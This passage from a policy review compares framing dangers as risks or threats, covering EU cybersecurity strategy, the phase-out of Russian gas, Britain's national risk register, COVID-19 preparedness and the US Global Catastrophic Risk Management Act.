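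The word counts show a smaller shift. "Deterrence" and "diplomacy" appeared for the first time in the 2020 strategy, and "prevention" disappeared, but the risk words as a group declined only slightly. The researcher concludes that the EU kept its older risk framing and added a threat framing. This fits the 2020 strategy, which still included many measures to make networks more resilient. Riskification and securitization can therefore run side by side for years.

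Some interviewees worried that the new framing's focus on attackers had drawn money and attention away from failures and mistakes, which also cause major incidents. Their concern looked reasonable in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Deterring hostile states would not have prevented it.

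Threat language also made some member states more protective of their own powers. They resisted an EU role in day-to-day operations, insisted that information sharing stay voluntary, and wanted national security and defense clearly excluded from new rules. One interviewee thought a major cyber crisis would always concern national security, and so would not suit a task force with staff from several countries. Earlier research found that the EU is more successful when it presents security measures as part of its internal market. As with the Polish gas treaty, describing a danger as a national security matter made governments take it seriously but also gave them a reason to deal with it themselves.

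The framing affected legislation less than strategy. The researcher treats the EU's Cybersecurity Act as a sign that member states accepted the threat-based approach, but they adopted the Act in 2019, a year before the strategy. The main law that followed, the NIS2 directive of December 2022, requires companies in important sectors to protect themselves against all kinds of hazards, including accidents, which is much closer to the language of 2013. Deterrence and diplomacy require a foreign ministry. A hospital can do little about hostile states, but it can maintain backups to help keep its computers working.

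Interviewees attributed the change in language mainly to growing international tension and large attacks. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks had spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals and shutting down computers at the shipping company Maersk. National governments were also becoming more aggressive, and in 2018 the US Department of Defense announced that it would "defend forward" by disrupting attackers at the source. The EU may therefore have changed its framing in response to events and the example of powerful states, rather than because treating something as a risk leads naturally to treating it as a threat.

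Framing can also shift from security to risk. Von Lucke and colleagues report that many German climate experts became less alarmist after the disappointing 2009 UN conference in Copenhagen and began to speak more of risks, some because they had come to see alarm as a mistake. British gas policy hardly moved in either direction between 2006 and 2015, despite two supply disruptions and the annexation of Crimea, so a risk framing can apparently last for a decade if the worst does not happen.

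### Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these framings much more severely. According to Dekeyrel, the EU had treated its dependence on imported energy as a risk for about two decades. In the months after the invasion, the Commission and many governments described Russia as using gas as a weapon, which Polish leaders had been saying since 2006. Russian companies did cut off several European customers, including Poland in April 2022.

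Some of the measures that followed were exceptional in the strict sense. In August 2022 EU governments agreed to reduce gas use by 15 percent, under a treaty clause for severe supply difficulties that let them act without a vote in the European Parliament. They used the same clause for a levy on the unusually high profits of fossil fuel companies. Germany, which had no terminal for importing liquefied gas when the war began, passed a law that let some terminal projects skip the usual environmental assessment. It opened its first terminal in December 2022.

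Marhold (2023), in *Towards a 'security-centred' energy transition*, argues that several of the EU's initiatives may conflict with its own market rules and with world trade law. Marhold still wants the EU to go further and recommends an energy policy of "security first, compliance second", which is a clear case for exceptional measures. Russia's share of the EU's imported gas fell from around 45 percent in 2000–2014 to 8 percent by May 2023, though Russia, rather than the EU's initiatives, caused much of the drop by closing pipelines.

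For years, however, the EU banned almost every other Russian fuel but not gas. It stopped buying seaborne oil and joined the G7 countries in capping the price that other buyers paid, but several member states still needed Russian gas. Leaders could describe Russia as a threat to Europe's survival while still buying its fuel. The framing made a ban easier to justify, but a complete ban had to wait until countries had found other suppliers.

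In January 2026 EU governments gave final approval to a regulation that phases out Russian gas imports. It bans new contracts and gives buyers time to leave existing ones. Short-term contracts had to end during 2026. Under long-term contracts, imports of liquefied gas must stop at the beginning of 2027 and imports of pipeline gas in autumn 2027, by November 1 at the latest. Customs authorities must check where gas was produced, member states must submit plans for replacing Russian supplies, and companies that break the rules face large fines. The Commission can suspend the ban for up to four weeks if a country declares an emergency and its supply is in serious danger.

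This regulation is hard to place on either side of Corry's distinction. It names a single hostile supplier and aims to end the danger for good, so it looks like securitization. But the EU adopted it through its ordinary legislative procedure, and it works by changing how Europeans buy gas. It also has no end date, so it will remain in force after a peace agreement unless the EU repeals it, whereas the EU has to renew its economic sanctions against Russia every six months by unanimous vote.

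Even whether anyone broke a rule is disputed. Supporters of the ban consider it a normal import law, while opponents consider it an exceptional measure presented as one. The Commission based its proposal on trade and energy law, so a qualified majority of governments was enough to pass it. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. Hungary argued that the ban was really a sanction, which it could have vetoed, and said it would challenge the regulation in court.

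The invasion therefore only partly resolves the second question. The EU quickly began to treat as a threat what it had long framed as a risk, but the danger itself had also changed. Dependence on Russia had made it possible to cut off Europe's gas, and in 2022 Russia did so. Officials who switched from talking about conditions to talking about attackers were describing the new situation fairly accurately.

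The crisis was also an unplanned test of the British and Polish policies. Poland's long-standing sense of threat had been useful, because the country had spent years looking for alternatives to Russian gas and opened a pipeline to Norwegian fields in the autumn of 2022. Britain's 2014 stress test turned out to be right, since the country did not run out of gas, but the test had left out the price. Gas became so expensive across Europe that the British government spent tens of billions of pounds on household and business energy bills. The government had framed the danger as a risk and measured it, but had paid more attention to whether there would be enough gas than to whether people could afford it.

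### The limits of studying framings

Most of these studies use discourse analysis, which is good at showing what officials said and when they began to say it. It is much less suited to showing that they would have acted differently if they had said something else. Researchers cannot observe what Poland would have done if it had described its gas supply as a manageable risk, or what the United States would have done if its think tanks had talked about farmers instead of national security.

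Comparing countries is a partial substitute, but Britain and Poland differed in ownership, suppliers, geography and history all at once. Judge and Maltby chose them as examples of market-led and state-led systems, and say more research is needed on countries in between. Four countries are also few for a theory with six possible framings. Von Lucke and colleagues found relatively little risk language and suspect they might have found more in Britain or among insurance companies. They also had trouble separating risk language from threat language, particularly in Mexico, where speakers often described threats in terms of risk.

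Researchers also sometimes infer the framing from the policy measures it is supposed to explain. The cybersecurity study counts a call for deterrence as a sign of a threat framing, so a strategy that proposes deterrence will almost always be coded as having one, whatever its drafters thought the problem was. To test whether framing influences policy, researchers have to code the description of the danger separately, preferably with coders who haven't seen the proposals. They could also compare agencies in the same country that describe the same danger differently, which would hold much of the history and geography constant.

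It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to a global catastrophe. Gas disruptions and computer attacks can kill people and cost billions, but they come nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity. Extreme climate change might, but the climate studies mostly concern wars, migration and ordinary disasters. Governments also had practice with these smaller dangers. The gas disputes of 2006 and 2009 gave them more than a decade's warning before 2022, and the attacks of 2017 came three years before the EU's new strategy. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might come without earlier episodes to learn from, and officials could go on treating it as a distant risk until it was too late to change their approach.

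## What risk management delivered: national registers and COVID-19

British officials had treated a pandemic as a risk for 15 years before COVID-19 arrived. From 2005 they consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country was nevertheless "ill prepared", although in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had believed it was among the best prepared in the world. On March 23, 2020, the government ordered almost everyone to stay at home, and some legal restrictions lasted until early 2022. By June 2023 official figures put deaths involving the disease at more than 225,000.

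This makes Britain a good test of whether treating a catastrophe as a risk protects people. Officials had identified the danger early, estimated how likely it was and kept it at the top of a list.

### How the British register works

A national risk register lists emergencies that could seriously harm a country, with estimates of how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, including floods, terrorist attacks and the failure of the water supply. Each risk has one responsible government department, which scores its likelihood and damage. Panels of outside experts then review the scores.

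The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how officials assess risks. For each risk, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. Officials then estimate the chance of the event over the next five years, or over the next two for malicious threats because these change faster. They place the estimate in one of five bands: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. Finally, they rate the damage from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) based on seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy.

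The pandemic scores 5 for damage and has a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years, or about 1 to 5.6 percent a year if the chance is the same every year. Many of the 95 risks would have similar consequences, such as a loss of essential services, so the government doesn't plan for each one separately. It also keeps national stockpiles and response teams that could help in several kinds of emergency.

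The method omits important parts of the risk of global catastrophe. It considers only a reasonable worst case for each event, which deliberately leaves out the most extreme versions. In 2014 and 2016, officials also excluded any event with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by a volcano at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in 200,000 over five years, which is far below the threshold for inclusion.

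The damage scale also stops at 5. The 2026 edition rates both a water supply failure and a pandemic as catastrophic, and an event that killed a tenth of humanity could score no higher. Nuclear war appears in the public list as a "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", and the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the published version. These choices are defensible in a document that helps hospitals and local councils prepare for emergencies. But readers would learn very little from it about how much the country should spend on preventing human extinction.

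### Slow-moving dangers

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Since July 2025, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has covered 26 dangers that cause harm over many years, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and reliance on global supply chains. Most are conditions that make other harms more likely, so they are closer to Corry's idea of a risk than the events in the register are. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, makes an outbreak of infectious disease more dangerous.

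Officials summarized the evidence on chronic risks, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks were likely to make others worse. They did not score the chronic risks, because they thought that estimates of probability and impact work less well for dangers that are systemic and have no clear beginning or end. Departments that update the classified assessment must now show how chronic risks affect the acute ones they are responsible for.

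This improves on a list of sudden events, and it covers some of the dull problems that Liu and colleagues thought could add up to a catastrophe. But it creates few obligations, and a department could comply with it while doing nothing about most of the risks. The measures described are examples that "may not represent current government policy", and the government plans only one more edition before the end of the current Parliament. One of the 26 risks, the spread of end-to-end encryption, has no published analysis because officials were still reviewing it.

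The government followed up by publishing an assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten British security, and then commissioning a three-year research program on warning signs. So far this work has mostly produced more information about the danger.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him in a briefing note that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk. They put the chance at 3 percent a year, because there had been three pandemics in the 20th century. They put the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, more than ten times the number killed on British roads. This overstates the danger, since most pandemics would be milder than the worst case, but the expected toll is still very large.

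The assessments' only two scenarios for infectious disease in people were a flu pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease other than flu, which officials modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. In 2019 they expected up to 820,000 deaths from the first and about 200 from the second. They had no scenario for a pandemic of a new disease other than flu, such as COVID-19.

The planners' assumptions about the response were a more serious mistake than any underestimate of the danger. Their flu scenario had over three times as many deaths as COVID-19 had caused in Britain by mid-2023, though lockdowns and vaccines kept the COVID-19 toll down. In the small-outbreak scenario, they assumed that health workers would stop the disease by tracing infected people's contacts. In the flu scenario, they left out all countermeasures because the effects were hard to predict, and planned mainly to cope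 with the sick and the dead. Nobody therefore planned to trace contacts on a national scale or to stop a large pandemic.

Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". As a minister, he had an obvious reason to blame plans written by other people, but the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the inquiry that he half agreed, though he said it was still sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. Hallett accepts the criticism and extends it to lockdown. Officials had not thought about suppressing a pandemic, so they had not examined the harm that suppression might do. In April 2022, a government board found that the assessments still contained no full analysis of this harm, even though lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 percent fall in national output between February and April 2020.

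So Britain's risk management did not prevent emergency politics, and it probably made the emergency worse. A government that can test people and trace their contacts can try that before closing schools and confining people to their homes. Britain had few such options ready in March 2020. Better preparation might not have prevented a lockdown, since many other countries also locked down, but it could have made the restrictions shorter or less severe.

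Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it and received only two interim plans by public health agencies, one of them for internal use, and is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. The flu strategy existed, but it dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as COVID-19 arrived. The Scottish government's risk assessment was mostly the British one with Scottish population figures. Planners throughout the country also paid too little attention to vulnerability, so they were slow to see how much worse the disease would be for people who were already poor or ill.

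Hallett rejects several witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already shown what such viruses could do. This is easier to say in hindsight. Experts across the Western world had advised that flu was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. But to meet the criticism, officials needed only to add a second large pandemic to their list, without predicting COVID-19 itself.

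### What the government changed

Hallett made ten recommendations. The UK government (2025) published a progress report on them that July, and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) covers the following year.

| Recommendation | Government action by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case | Began a review of the method, with changes due from 2027 |
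| Stop relying on one lead department in emergencies that affect the whole country | Kept lead departments, but made the Cabinet Office a joint leader |
| Write one emergency strategy for the whole UK | Declined, calling it "unwieldy", and wrote separate plans |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Held one in autumn 2025, and planned a large exercise on some emergency every year from 2026 to 2030 |
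| Publish the findings within three months of an exercise | Said that this could take up to 12 months |
| Create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness | Agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny, and tested a system of expert panels |

Exercise PEGASUS, held in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The government used its early findings in a new pandemic strategy, published in March 2026, and planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. Britain did much less after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009.

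However, the most basic change, from a single worst case to a range of scenarios, has been slow. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, was already worried that people might mistake a single worst case for a prediction. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using a range in 2021, and Hallett did so again in 2024. If the changes arrive in 2027, they will come 17 years after Hine's review.

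It is also hard to tell how much safer the country is. Hallett complained that before 2020 the government had "reams of documentation" but too little ability to test people and trace infections. Much of what it has reported since consists of strategies, boards and reviews, which may improve that ability but don't prove it exists. The full report on PEGASUS, which the government aims to finish this winter, should be better evidence if officials publish what went wrong.

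### An American law on global catastrophe

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The act, now part of the U.S. Code, covers much of what the British register leaves out. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, a narrower definition than Bostrom's.

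The law gives the secretary of homeland security two main tasks. The first is to report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years. The report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, separate estimates for the most worrying threats where feasible, and a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones. The department must also predict whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade and explain what limits its ability to predict this.

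The second task is to add a strategy for catastrophes to the government's existing emergency plans. The strategy must explain how officials would meet people's basic needs, even if several kinds of critical infrastructure stopped working for a long time. It must also promote "personal and local readiness and non-reliance on government relief", the attitude Joseph criticizes in foreign aid.

According to U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*, an earlier version of the bill would have given much of this work to a committee of agencies and required a national exercise to test the plan. In the final law, the secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment with officials from more than a dozen other parts of the government.

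The department and FEMA asked for help from a research center that the RAND Corporation runs for them, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*. The resulting report, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues' *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, came out in autumn 2024, roughly ten months after its legal deadline. It covers artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its main conclusion, as RAND summarized it in a newsletter, is that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade, although the danger from volcanoes, asteroids and comets should stay about the same.

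The law was still in force in the official edition of June 2025, and the next report isn't due until 2033, which is a long wait if the risk is growing. The strategy is harder to track than the report because the sentence that requires it sets no date. The law also requires less than its name suggests. The department must recommend legislation that would help it assess the risks, but the report doesn't have to recommend ways to reduce them, so even an excellent report could satisfy the law without making a nuclear war or a pandemic less likely.

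### What policymakers say about catastrophic risk

Registers and laws don't show whether the people who work with them expect them to help. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, put this question to 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. All of them dealt with policy on biotechnology or artificial intelligence, some as civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others at companies or campaign groups. Nathan and Hyams found them through trusted contacts, who then suggested others, and interviewed each for 30 to 80 minutes.

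Most doubted that existing arrangements would work. Early in 2020 a UN specialist in health security said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior government adviser compared pandemics to terrorism, which the United States had taken much more seriously after September 11, and feared that the world would likewise take pandemics more seriously only after a disaster.

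Interviewees gave two kinds of explanation. Some pointed to interests and incentives. Health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not happen, and a government that makes a scarce vaccine will give it to its own citizens first. Others thought that catastrophic risks are often neglected almost by accident. One compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who can only deal with the next thing. Another said that health officials will struggle to get money from the treasury for "preparedness" because the word has no standard meaning in a budget.

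These people were more hopeful about what one person could do. One described persuading a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research. The aide's member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. These people disagreed about whether to use the phrase "global catastrophe" at all. One thought it scares senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like the language officials already use.

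Nathan and Hyams don't claim that their 16 interviewees represent all policymakers. People who agree to a long interview about catastrophic risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Some of the interviews also took place after COVID-19 had begun, when it was easy to be pessimistic. But the adviser who made the terrorism comparison spoke before the pandemic, and described what later happened in Britain fairly accurately.

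### Bad practice or a lack of pressure

One reading of this record is that British officials managed risk badly, by choosing the wrong scenarios, ignoring prevention and not checking whether their plans existed. If so, better methods should give better protection. The other reading is that methods matter less, because listing a danger gives politicians no reason to spend money on it.

The best evidence that risk management practice matters is that officials wrote plans for flu because it was on the list and neglected other pandemics because they were not. The faults were also specific, and people inside the system knew how to fix them. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly well to plan for handling emergencies, but less reliably to prevent them.

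But Walport's letter also supports the other reading. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, warned the head of the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments that they did not adequately show how one risk could set off another. She agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began before she had done so. The government called a pandemic its highest risk, yet she told the inquiry that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken more staff than the unit realistically had.

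In Northern Ireland, a better scenario would not have helped, because the health department had correctly identified the problem but did too little about it before the pandemic. Its risk register for 2018–2019 stated that the health and care system might be unable to cope with an emergency because of inadequate planning. The department told the inquiry that it lacked the resources to do more.

A serious outbreak can create the missing pressure to prepare. South Korea had 186 cases of MERS in 2015, after which it reformed its disease control law and prepared to test people quickly. In early 2020 it tested and traced contacts much faster than Britain did. Britain had also known about MERS, but had only a handful of cases.

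Bad practice best explains why the plans had such a large gap when COVID-19 arrived, while the lack of pressure explains why the gap stayed open for so long. Pressure without better methods would probably have led to more preparation for flu, some of which, such as spare hospital capacity, would also have helped against COVID-19. If the methods had improved without any pressure, Britain would have had an accurate scenario that few people acted on. The register is unlikely to create that pressure by itself, since the government writes it for emergency planners and businesses rather than for voters.

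Hallett argues that the country should prepare for a pandemic in much the same way as for a threat from a hostile state. This resembles Sears's argument that the security label would bring urgency and money, although most of what Hallett recommends is ordinary planning. The government has since moved some way in this direction, and now calls resilience a fundamental part of its national security strategy. But pandemics then have to compete with actual hostile states for attention. In the foreword to the Cabinet Office's 2026 report, the security minister writes about Russia, the Middle East, cyberattacks and storms, but does not mention pandemics.
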